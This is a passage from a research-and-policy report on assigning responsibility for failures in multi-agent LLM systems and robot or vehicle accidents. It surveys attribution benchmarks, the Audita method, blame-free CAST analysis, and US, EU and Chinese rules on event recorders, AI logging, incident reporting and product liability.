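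Sometimes naming one agent does not fully explain a failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that 45% of the hand-built Who&When failures ended in a crash involving the model provider's content filter, after which the surrounding software produced a final answer that no agent had written. They also read 95 failed runs in full. In 72% of these, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of that group no agent acted on the evidence. An earlier agent's mistake and a later agent's failure to catch it could both be but-for causes, but a single label records only one of them.

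The position of the labels can also inflate scores. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that a method that always names the last step, without reading the log, was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. Most failures in the data came from simulated customer-service agents that gave up too early, so there was no wrong action to find, and the label marked where the agent stopped. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures. On those 66, always naming the last step did little better than chance.

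A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, doesn't rely on human judgement to identify the cause of a failure. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, which produced 12,326 failures with known causes. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent cases because existing methods already solve nearly all of them. Every inserted error is a but-for cause, since the run succeeded without it, so the benchmark can't show how a method would handle two errors that were each enough to cause the failure.

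When errors combine, *DCFA* (2026) selects the one whose correction would reduce the failure most. This method can't choose between the two speed orders, since correcting either one alone changes nothing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says some harms have no decisive step because they emerge from many individually reasonable actions. It calls this "diffuse causation" and attributes such harms only to the whole group of agents.

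### Audita's approach

Audita can report several causes or none. It calculates each participant's degree of responsibility from the signed messages and checks every proposed cause by replay. It then combines the results under the four headings of negligence law.

| Heading | What Audita checks |
|---|---|
| Duty | Which rules applied to the participant, such as "send a stop order when a person enters" |
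| Breach | Whether the participant's own messages, or a missing message, broke a rule |
| Causation | The degree of responsibility, from 0 to 1 |
| Harm | What happened and how severe it was |

A participant counts as culpable only if it broke a rule and its conduct was a cause of the harm. Du and Chen use a simulated attack to show why both conditions are necessary. In the attack, a malicious program sends a harmful command only if it has received an ordinary message from another program. The harm would not have occurred without that message, so the innocent program gets a causal responsibility score of 1. In 600 simulated attacks of this and a related kind, the innocent participant always got this score, but Audita never found it culpable because it had broken no rule.

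#### Tests on maths problems

Du and Chen first tested Audita on a group of language models that solved school maths problems together. A planner set up each problem, three solvers worked on it, an aggregator combined their answers and a verifier checked the result. The error in the table is the sum of the differences between each method's responsibility scores and the correct ones.

| Method | Error |
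|---|---|
| Language model reading the log | 0.589 |
| Removing one message at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley values, which average the difference each participant makes across all possible groups | 0.223 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Audita | 0.159 |

The comparison with the language-model judge overstates Audita's advantage, because the correct scores used the same theory of responsibility as Audita, including its duties. Under that theory, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible in 95% to 98% of the failures, but the judge could name only one of them. Shapley values are a better comparison, and they outperformed Audita when the group used the smallest model (0.041 against 0.111, where lower is better).

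Audita's advantage also depends on replay. On Who&When, whose logs cannot be rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases, while judges using the same underlying model scored between 41.3% and 51.1%.

#### CulpaBench

Du and Chen also built CulpaBench, a benchmark of more than 1,000 accidents in a simulated facility where robots work near people. In the safety cases, harm occurs when a robot comes within half a metre of a person. The simulator finds the correct answer by rerunning each accident without certain commands. To choose realistic patterns, Du and Chen collected 42 public records of robot accidents, mainly from US workplace-safety agencies.

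| Pattern in the accident records | Records |
|---|---|
| One wrong command | 11 |
| A missing safeguard, such as an absent supervisor or a machine that nobody had locked out | 11 |
| Unexpected start-up during maintenance | 7 |
| A command that was overtaken, or a protection that someone had defeated | 6 |
| Several failures that were all necessary | 6 |
| An error passed down a chain of commands | 1 |

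None of the 42 records involved two causes that were each enough to cause the harm on their own. Du and Chen took that pattern from legal and philosophical writing. It is the best-known failure of the but-for test, and it may be rare in robot accidents, but 42 records are too few to be sure. Even if they were a random sample, finding no such case would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%. Missing safeguards were much more common, so the difficulty with omissions matters more in practice.

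In 300 simulated accidents, an outside event caused the harm and no participant was to blame. Audita named nobody in any of them. The language-model judges named someone in every run, although their instructions allowed the answer "NONE". This is a serious weakness in an investigator, but the judges used Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model, and a current one might do better.

In another 74 accidents, a robot struck a worker during maintenance because nobody had sent the required stop order. Audita identified the missing order every time. The judges blamed an innocent participant in 67% to 100% of runs unless the list of candidates included the supervisor who should have sent the order. An investigator who considers only the participants in the log may make the same mistake.

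Audita made no errors on any of CulpaBench's main accident patterns. Du and Chen calculated the right answers with separate code, so this is good evidence that the software applies its definitions correctly. The result does not show that the definitions are right or that Audita would work on a real robot, where nobody can rerun events exactly.

Audita also relies on exact replay, secure signing keys and a record that captures every influence between participants. The harm must begin at a definite moment, which excludes gradual harms such as months of overexposure to fumes. Search time roughly doubles with each added candidate, rising from 0.92 seconds with 8 interacting candidates to 62 seconds with 14. At that rate, 30 candidates would take about 47 days.

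#### Whoever writes the duties shapes the verdict

Du and Chen also kept the causes in their simulated cases the same and changed only the duty standard. The degrees of responsibility did not change, but the finding of who was culpable flipped in 69.8% of cases.

This follows from how Audita defines culpability. Suppose a car's learned model fails to recognise a stopped vehicle and the car hits it. Whether the controller is culpable depends on its registered duty, even though the log is the same. If the duty is to brake for every obstacle it detects, the controller complied, because it detected none. If the duty is to detect any stopped vehicle within 100 metres, the controller breached it and is culpable.

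A manufacturer that wrote its own duties could choose ones that its system would rarely break. To prevent this, someone independent should approve the duties before any accident, and anyone who makes a finding of culpability should state which duties they applied.

Even with better duties, learned controllers will often follow every rule and still make harmful mistakes. Du and Chen prove that when such mistakes are possible, no standard that relies on the record alone can catch every harmful mistake without also condemning participants who complied. In these cases, Audita would report that the controller caused the harm but was not culpable, which leaves open whether the company that built or approved it was culpable.

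### Analysing an accident without assigning blame

Some accident investigators do not ask who was culpable. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, set out the best-known version of this approach in her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World*. Her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. A regulator controls a company through rules and inspections, the company controls its operators through training and procedures, and operators and software control the machine. An accident happens when these controls fail to keep the system within safe limits, which is possible even if every part works as designed.

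CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is the matching method for investigating accidents. Investigators identify the limits that should have prevented the harm and draw the control structure that was meant to enforce them. They ask what each person, organisation and program in that structure did, what information each had, and why the action seemed reasonable at the time. They then look for problems across the whole structure, such as poor communication or gradual changes that nobody reviewed, and recommend improvements.

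An investigator applying CAST to the Tempe crash would ask why Uber thought one operator was enough, why the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, and why Vasquez received no alert when the one-second delay began. The investigator would also ask why looking at a phone had come to seem safe to Vasquez. The analysis would not rank these factors or calculate anyone's share of responsibility.

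The main argument for this approach is that blame tends to end an inquiry too early. Investigators who stop at "the operator was not watching" may recommend telling operators to watch, but if they ask why she was not watching, they may recommend a second operator or a better alert. People may also speak more openly if investigators are not trying to establish their guilt. CAST also produces no verdict on culpability that someone could reverse by rewriting the duties.

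CAST has no formula for how much each factor mattered and no rule for when to stop looking for more, so two competent teams may emphasise different causes. But injured people, insurers and courts still need to know who should pay. An analysis that finds everyone contributed to the harm can also protect a company that knowingly took a serious risk.

The Iberian blackout shows how hard it is to keep blame out of an investigation. The expert panel declined to assign liability, but the grid operator and the power companies still used its findings against each other.

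Du and Chen intend Audita to support blame-free analysis, not replace it, and suggest that blame-free and liability inquiries could use the same record. Sharing machine data makes sense because a valve's position doesn't depend on who asks about it. Sharing witness statements is riskier because an operator who expects an interview to be used in a liability inquiry has good reason to say less in it.

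## What does the law require to be recorded and disclosed?

Dividing responsibility, however it is done, requires a record of what happened. Companies keep some records for their own purposes, but an injured person can count only on those the law requires.

The law can require a machine to record data, a company to report an accident to a regulator, and a company to disclose evidence to someone else. These duties are separate, so a company can have one without the others. For example, US carmakers must report a serious driver-assist crash within days of learning about it, but their cars don't have to record what the system did.

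### US event data recorders

Part 563 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations governs event data recorders in cars and other light vehicles. It does not require carmakers to install one, though NHTSA estimates that 99.5% of 2021 models could record such data. A recorder must store the car's speed, the accelerator position and whether the brake was on, along with seat-belt and airbag data. It must store steering input only if the manufacturer has chosen to record it. The manufacturer must also make sure a tool for reading the data is on sale. This requirement helps explain why police could read the airbag modules in the two BlueCruise crashes but depended on Ford for the other modules.

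Part 563 does not require recorders to store data about driver-assist systems, such as whether a system was on, what it detected or whether it warned the driver. The Fords' airbag modules stored a few values for automatic emergency braking, but the NTSB noted that the regulation did not require them.

Since 2006 the rule has required five seconds of data before a crash, at two readings a second. In 2015 Congress told NHTSA to determine how many seconds of data investigators need, and NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raised the requirement to 20 seconds at ten readings a second. This increases the number of readings for each signal from about 10 to about 200.

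NHTSA's research supports both the longer recording and the faster sampling rate. Five seconds of data captured less than 1% of the total time of an intersection event, while 20 seconds captures up to 95% of the stages of crossing an intersection, including rolling through a stop or running a red light. The faster sampling rate matters for disputes like Toyota's because a driver can press the wrong pedal and release it between two readings half a second apart.

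The new requirement was due to apply to every recorder-equipped vehicle built from September 1, 2027. Carmakers objected that longer recordings need more memory and larger capacitors, which keep a recorder running long enough to save its data if the car loses power. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) accepted the objection and set a slower timetable.

| Vehicles built in the year from | Share of a manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles that must comply |
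|---|---|
| September 1, 2028 | 25% |
| September 1, 2029 | 50% |
| September 1, 2030 | 75% |
| September 1, 2031, and afterwards | 100% |

Small manufacturers have until 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until 2033.

NHTSA estimates that the upgrade costs between $0.87 and $2.20 per vehicle. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, argued that a delay was not justified because the change needed only minor software updates and a little memory. NHTSA's best reply depends on a weakness in its own rule, which leaves recorders optional. A carmaker that could not meet the 2027 date could lawfully have switched its recorders off, and the industry's trade association had warned that this might happen.

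Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in an event data recorder belong to the vehicle's owner or lessee. Other people may access the data only with consent, under a court order or in a few other cases, such as a federal safety investigation. The Act does not cover data that a car sends to its manufacturer. It would not by itself have given anyone a right to the Key Largo snapshot.

### Nine years of requests for automation data

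The NTSB can recommend rules but cannot make them. In 2017, after investigating a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, it asked the Department of Transportation to define the data that investigators need when an automated system may have been driving. The definition was to cover control status and the frequency and duration of "control actions". The NTSB asked NHTSA to use that definition as a benchmark for new vehicles and to make the data readily available at least to federal investigators and regulators. It also asked for a standard reporting format.

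By 2020 the NTSB had classed the response to all three requests as unacceptable. In late 2024 the department's agenda included a first step towards adding automation data to Part 563, but NHTSA dropped the plan in 2025. In March 2026 the NTSB closed the three requests, again classing the response as unacceptable, and replaced them.

NTSB (2026) sent the new recommendations to NHTSA in April. One is that all new cars capable of Level 2 driving should record at least the following:

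- whether the system was available
- whether it was engaged, or had refused to engage
- what alerts it gave the driver
- faults in the system and in related functions, such as emergency braking and driver monitoring

Another is that these cars should automatically notify the manufacturer of any crash it has to report.

The new list is more concrete than the 2017 request, so NHTSA could turn it into a rule more easily. But it is also narrower, because the minimum list does not include control actions, such as the steering and braking that a system commands, and the recommendation no longer includes ready access for investigators. With only these items, investigators in San Antonio would have known that BlueCruise was engaged, but not whether it had detected the stopped Honda. A 20-second recording would also have missed the alert 29 seconds before impact.

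NHTSA published the rule delaying the 20-second requirement about five weeks after the NTSB's letter. The rule did not change the list of recorded data. The agency also declined to adopt IEEE 1616.1 because doing so was outside the scope of its proposal. That voluntary standard would not have covered Level 2 systems.

### Reporting crashes to NHTSA

NHTSA's crash-reporting rule is an order addressed to named companies. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It also covers failed attempts to switch a system on in the 30 seconds before a crash.

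| Result of the crash | Level 2 system | Level 3, 4 or 5 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Other property damage | No report | Monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the vehicle hit something or crashed alone |

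The NTSB's March 2026 report still lists a tow-away as a reason to report a Level 2 crash, but NHTSA removed that criterion in the 2025 version of its crash-reporting order.

The five days start when the company receives notice from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the account. A company that fails to report faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. But the order doesn't require vehicles to record anything. If a company lacks some of the information, it only has to supply what it has and explain why the rest is missing, so a carmaker whose vehicles store very little can still comply.

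The order allows confidentiality claims only for the three items that Tesla withholds. For the narrative, the company must bracket the specific words it wants to protect, and NHTSA asks for "narrowly tailored" claims. Tesla's redaction of nearly every narrative is hard to reconcile with these instructions.

In May 2026, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) rejected a proposal to drop Level 2 systems and kept the order in its current form. The order runs for three years from its issue in April 2025. The agency is drafting a regulation to make the duty permanent, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). According to the notice, the agency's follow-up with companies since June 2025 has contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. This is good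 evidence that the reports serve their purpose of helping NHTSA find defects. They are much less useful for establishing what caused a particular crash.

### Vehicle recorders in Europe and China

Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 has required event data recorders in new types of car since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. Drivers cannot switch the recorder off. It must store the car's speed and braking and the state of its safety and accident-avoidance systems. As the NTSB points out, these systems include adaptive cruise control and automatic steering, so the record effectively covers Level 2 driving.

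Under UN Regulation 160, which contains the technical details for European recorders, readings of speed, accelerator and brake begin five seconds before a crash. The NTSB cites that regulation but wrote that European recorders cover the 30 seconds before an event. The EU regulation doesn't support that figure either, since it requires data from the period "shortly before, during and immediately after a collision" without giving a number of seconds. European recorders therefore store better data than American ones but don't go back further. As the new US timetable takes effect, American recordings will become four times as long.

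UN Regulation 157 requires cars with an automated lane-keeping system, a Level 3 system, to have a second recorder. This recorder, called the data storage system for automated driving, logs time-stamped events instead of continuous readings.

| | Event data recorder (UN Regulation 160) | Automated-driving recorder (UN Regulation 157) |
|---|---|---|
| Stores | Speed, pedals and the state of assistance systems | Each time the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a serious failure |
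| Starts | When a crash triggers it | At each event, whether or not there is a crash |
| Best evidence of | How the car moved | Who or what was driving |
| Main gap | Anything before the last five seconds | What the system detected and commanded |

The automated-driving recorder must also store the reason the system switched off, such as the driver steering or braking. The car in Key Largo did not record this. Each event must be traceable to the software version running at the time, even after a later update. How long the data remain available depends on national law. Germany requires the data to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident.

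Neither recorder stores the commands a controller sent. For Level 2 systems, UN Regulation 171 also requires manufacturers to monitor their systems in use and report safety-critical events to the authority that approved the car, but this is a duty to report events, not to record commands.

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted global rules for driverless vehicles that extend recording to higher levels of automation. The United States voted for the rules. NHTSA had explained a month earlier that a vote in favour would oblige it to start a rulemaking on whether to adopt such requirements at home, but not to adopt them.

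China's mandatory standard GB 44497-2024, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires a recorder in vehicles with automated driving (Level 3 and above). In September 2025 the industry ministry published a draft standard for Level 2 systems that also included data recording. American rules have no equivalent for Level 2 or for Level 3 and above.

### Logs under the EU AI Act

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, apply to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations, monitor the system after sale and supervise its operation. The article lists specific entries only for certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, so it does not specify that a controller must log its inputs, commands, actuator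 feedback or model version. A provider could probably satisfy Article 12 with a log at level 0 of Mahale's scale, which contains whatever events the provider chooses to record.

Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep these logs for at least six months. Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Each must keep only the logs under its control. If a factory's AI controller runs on a third company's servers, and that company holds the only log, the provider and the deployer may each argue that they had no duty to keep it. The market authorities can demand the provider's logs with a reasoned request, but the Act gives an injured person no similar right.

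Six months is a short time to keep logs that may be needed for an accident claim. The provider must keep the system's technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator could have a complete description of a controller but no record of what it did on the day of the accident.

#### Serious incidents

Providers must report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious injuries, serious damage to property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, but within ten days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure.

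Article 73(6) then requires the provider to investigate without delay. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects replay, because the provider may not retrain or patch the model after an accident without telling them first. But the article binds only the provider, so a technician who restarts the controller to restore a building's cooling can still erase its working memory.

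The reporting duty also depends on someone first suspecting that the AI system contributed to an incident. The provider must report the incident once it has established a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If the repair crew writes "stuck valve" in the log book, the provider may never hear of the incident.

#### Dates, standards and products

The high-risk duties for uses listed in the Act's Annex III were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but now start on December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly, which matters for building controls that may run for decades.

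One of the missing standards, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and is still a draft. Once the final version is published and the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it will be presumed to meet the parts of the Act it covers. Until then, providers have to decide for themselves what an adequate log contains.

The rules for high-risk AI embedded in products apply from August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The Act leaves vehicles to vehicle law, so its logging articles, including Article 12, do not apply to them directly. But the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The 2026 regulation also amended the EU's machinery law, and it lets the Commission limit the AI Act's requirements where product law already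 gives equivalent protection. A machine builder therefore has to check the machinery rules first to see whether Article 12 applies.

#### Which plants and buildings are covered?

Annex III of the EU AI Act includes AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

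Most learned controllers in buildings do jobs such as choosing the temperature of chilled water to save energy. The European Union regulation limits "safety function" to systems whose provider intends them to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. It excludes systems intended solely for performance optimisation, automation or convenience. An energy-saving controller would therefore normally have no safety function, even though a mistake by it could overheat a data centre.

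The narrower definition is sensible in that few people would want the same paperwork for an office thermostat as for a gas network. But it makes coverage depend heavily on how the provider describes its product. The Act's original definition also covered components whose failure endangers people or property, so it could still be argued that some cooling controllers count.

### Machinery and industrial plants

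Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, applies from January 20, 2027 and has more specific logging rules than the AI Act. Machinery must be able to keep two kinds of record:

- **Software changes:** a tracing log of interventions and of each version of safety software uploaded after sale, kept for five years after the upload.
- **Safety decisions:** for machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy, data on how software-based safety systems made their decisions, kept for one year.

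If someone updated the machine between the accident and the inspection, the first log would help an investigator establish which version was running at the time of the accident. The second log covers only decisions made by safety systems. If a learned planner swings a robot's arm towards a worker and a separate safety system fails to stop it, the regulation doesn't require a record of the planner's decision.

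Both logs are kept only to show a national authority that the machine complies with the regulation. An injured worker has no right to demand them under the regulation and has to ask a court for them.

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety rule covers plants that hold large quantities of hazardous chemicals. These plants must begin investigating a serious release or a near miss within 48 hours and keep the report for five years. The report must list the factors that contributed, but the rule does not specify what a controller must record, so investigators may have few controller records to work from.

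### The new Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 changes what an injured person in Europe has to prove. It covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI, as a product. Each member state has to put the directive into its own law.

The claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. But Article 9 lets them ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence once they have presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is a file of unlabelled numbers.

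Article 10 sets out when the court must presume a fact in the claimant's favour. It must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. It must presume causation if the product was defective and the damage is typical of such a defect. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, for example because of technical complexity, the claimant need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

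#### A claimant without the log

Suppose in 2028 a delivery robot knocks down a woman in the lobby of her apartment building and breaks her wrist. The manufacturer says she stepped into its path. The woman has no log, but a neighbour saw the robot speed up. The neighbour's statement probably makes the woman's claim plausible enough for the court to order disclosure, and the case then depends on the log.

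| State of the log | Her position on defect |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer discloses it | The log may prove or disprove her account |
| The manufacturer has it but does not disclose it | The court presumes a defect |
| The robot could not keep a log, though the law required one | The court presumes a defect, if the requirement was meant to protect against this kind of harm |
| No log exists and no law required one | She must show an obvious malfunction, or excessive difficulty and a likely defect |

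The directive's preamble mentions products that lack a legally required means of logging. The recording rule therefore also affects how a claim is proved, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to comply.

The last row is the hardest for her. Suppose the other evidence leaves a 35% chance that the controller sent a bad command, 25% that a motor stuck, 35% that she stepped into the robot's path, and 5% that an intruder was responsible. An investigator could not name the cause. But the robot is one product, so a bad command and a sticking motor could both be defects for which its manufacturer is liable. Together they make a defect 60% likely. The directive gives no percentage for "likely", but if the court takes it to mean more probable than not, she could win without anyone establishing whether the controller or the motor was at fault.

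She may lose the evidence in the log if she waits. She normally has three years to sue from when she knew of the damage, the defect and who was responsible, but a log kept under the AI Act may lawfully be deleted after six months, and the defendant has to disclose only evidence it still has. She should ask the manufacturer and the building's owner in writing to preserve the log as soon as possible.

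The directive also does not cover many of the harms in this field. Only people, not companies, can claim under it, and it excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. A bank whose servers overheat would have to rely on its contract or on national law. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove.

### Which rules reach building controls?

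Few of the recording rules apply to ordinary building automation. A chiller or an air handling unit may count as machinery, but the computer that sets its target temperatures usually does not. The AI Act covers a building controller only if the controller is high-risk.

Directive (EU) 2024/1275 contains the most direct requirement for building controls to keep a log. Non-residential buildings in the EU with heating or air-conditioning systems above 290 kilowatts must have automation that continuously monitors and logs energy use, where this is technically and economically feasible. The threshold falls to 70 kilowatts at the end of 2029. Such a log might show that a building was heating and cooling the same air, but it would not necessarily show whether a controller, a technician or a leaking valve was responsible.

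| Rule | Who must act | What, and for how long | Who may read it | Building controls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 563 | Carmakers that fit a recorder | 5 seconds before a crash, rising to 20 | Owner or lessee; others by consent, court order or exception | No |
| NHTSA's reporting order | Named vehicle and equipment companies | A report of each qualifying crash; no recording duty | NHTSA; the public, with redactions | No |
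| EU event data recorder | Carmakers | About 5 seconds before a crash | National authorities, for accident research and analysis | No |
| UN Regulation 157 | Makers of cars with automated lane keeping | Changes of control; period set by national law | Set by national law | No |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI | Event logs, at least 6 months | Provider, deployer and authorities | Only if high-risk |
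| EU Machinery Regulation | Machine manufacturers | Software changes, 5 years; safety decisions, 1 year | National authorities, on request | Some equipment, such as chillers |
| EU buildings directive | Owners of large non-residential buildings | Energy use; no fixed period | Mainly the owner | Yes |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Defendants in court | Relevant evidence they still hold; no recording duty | Claimant, under court control | Yes, for injuries and private property |
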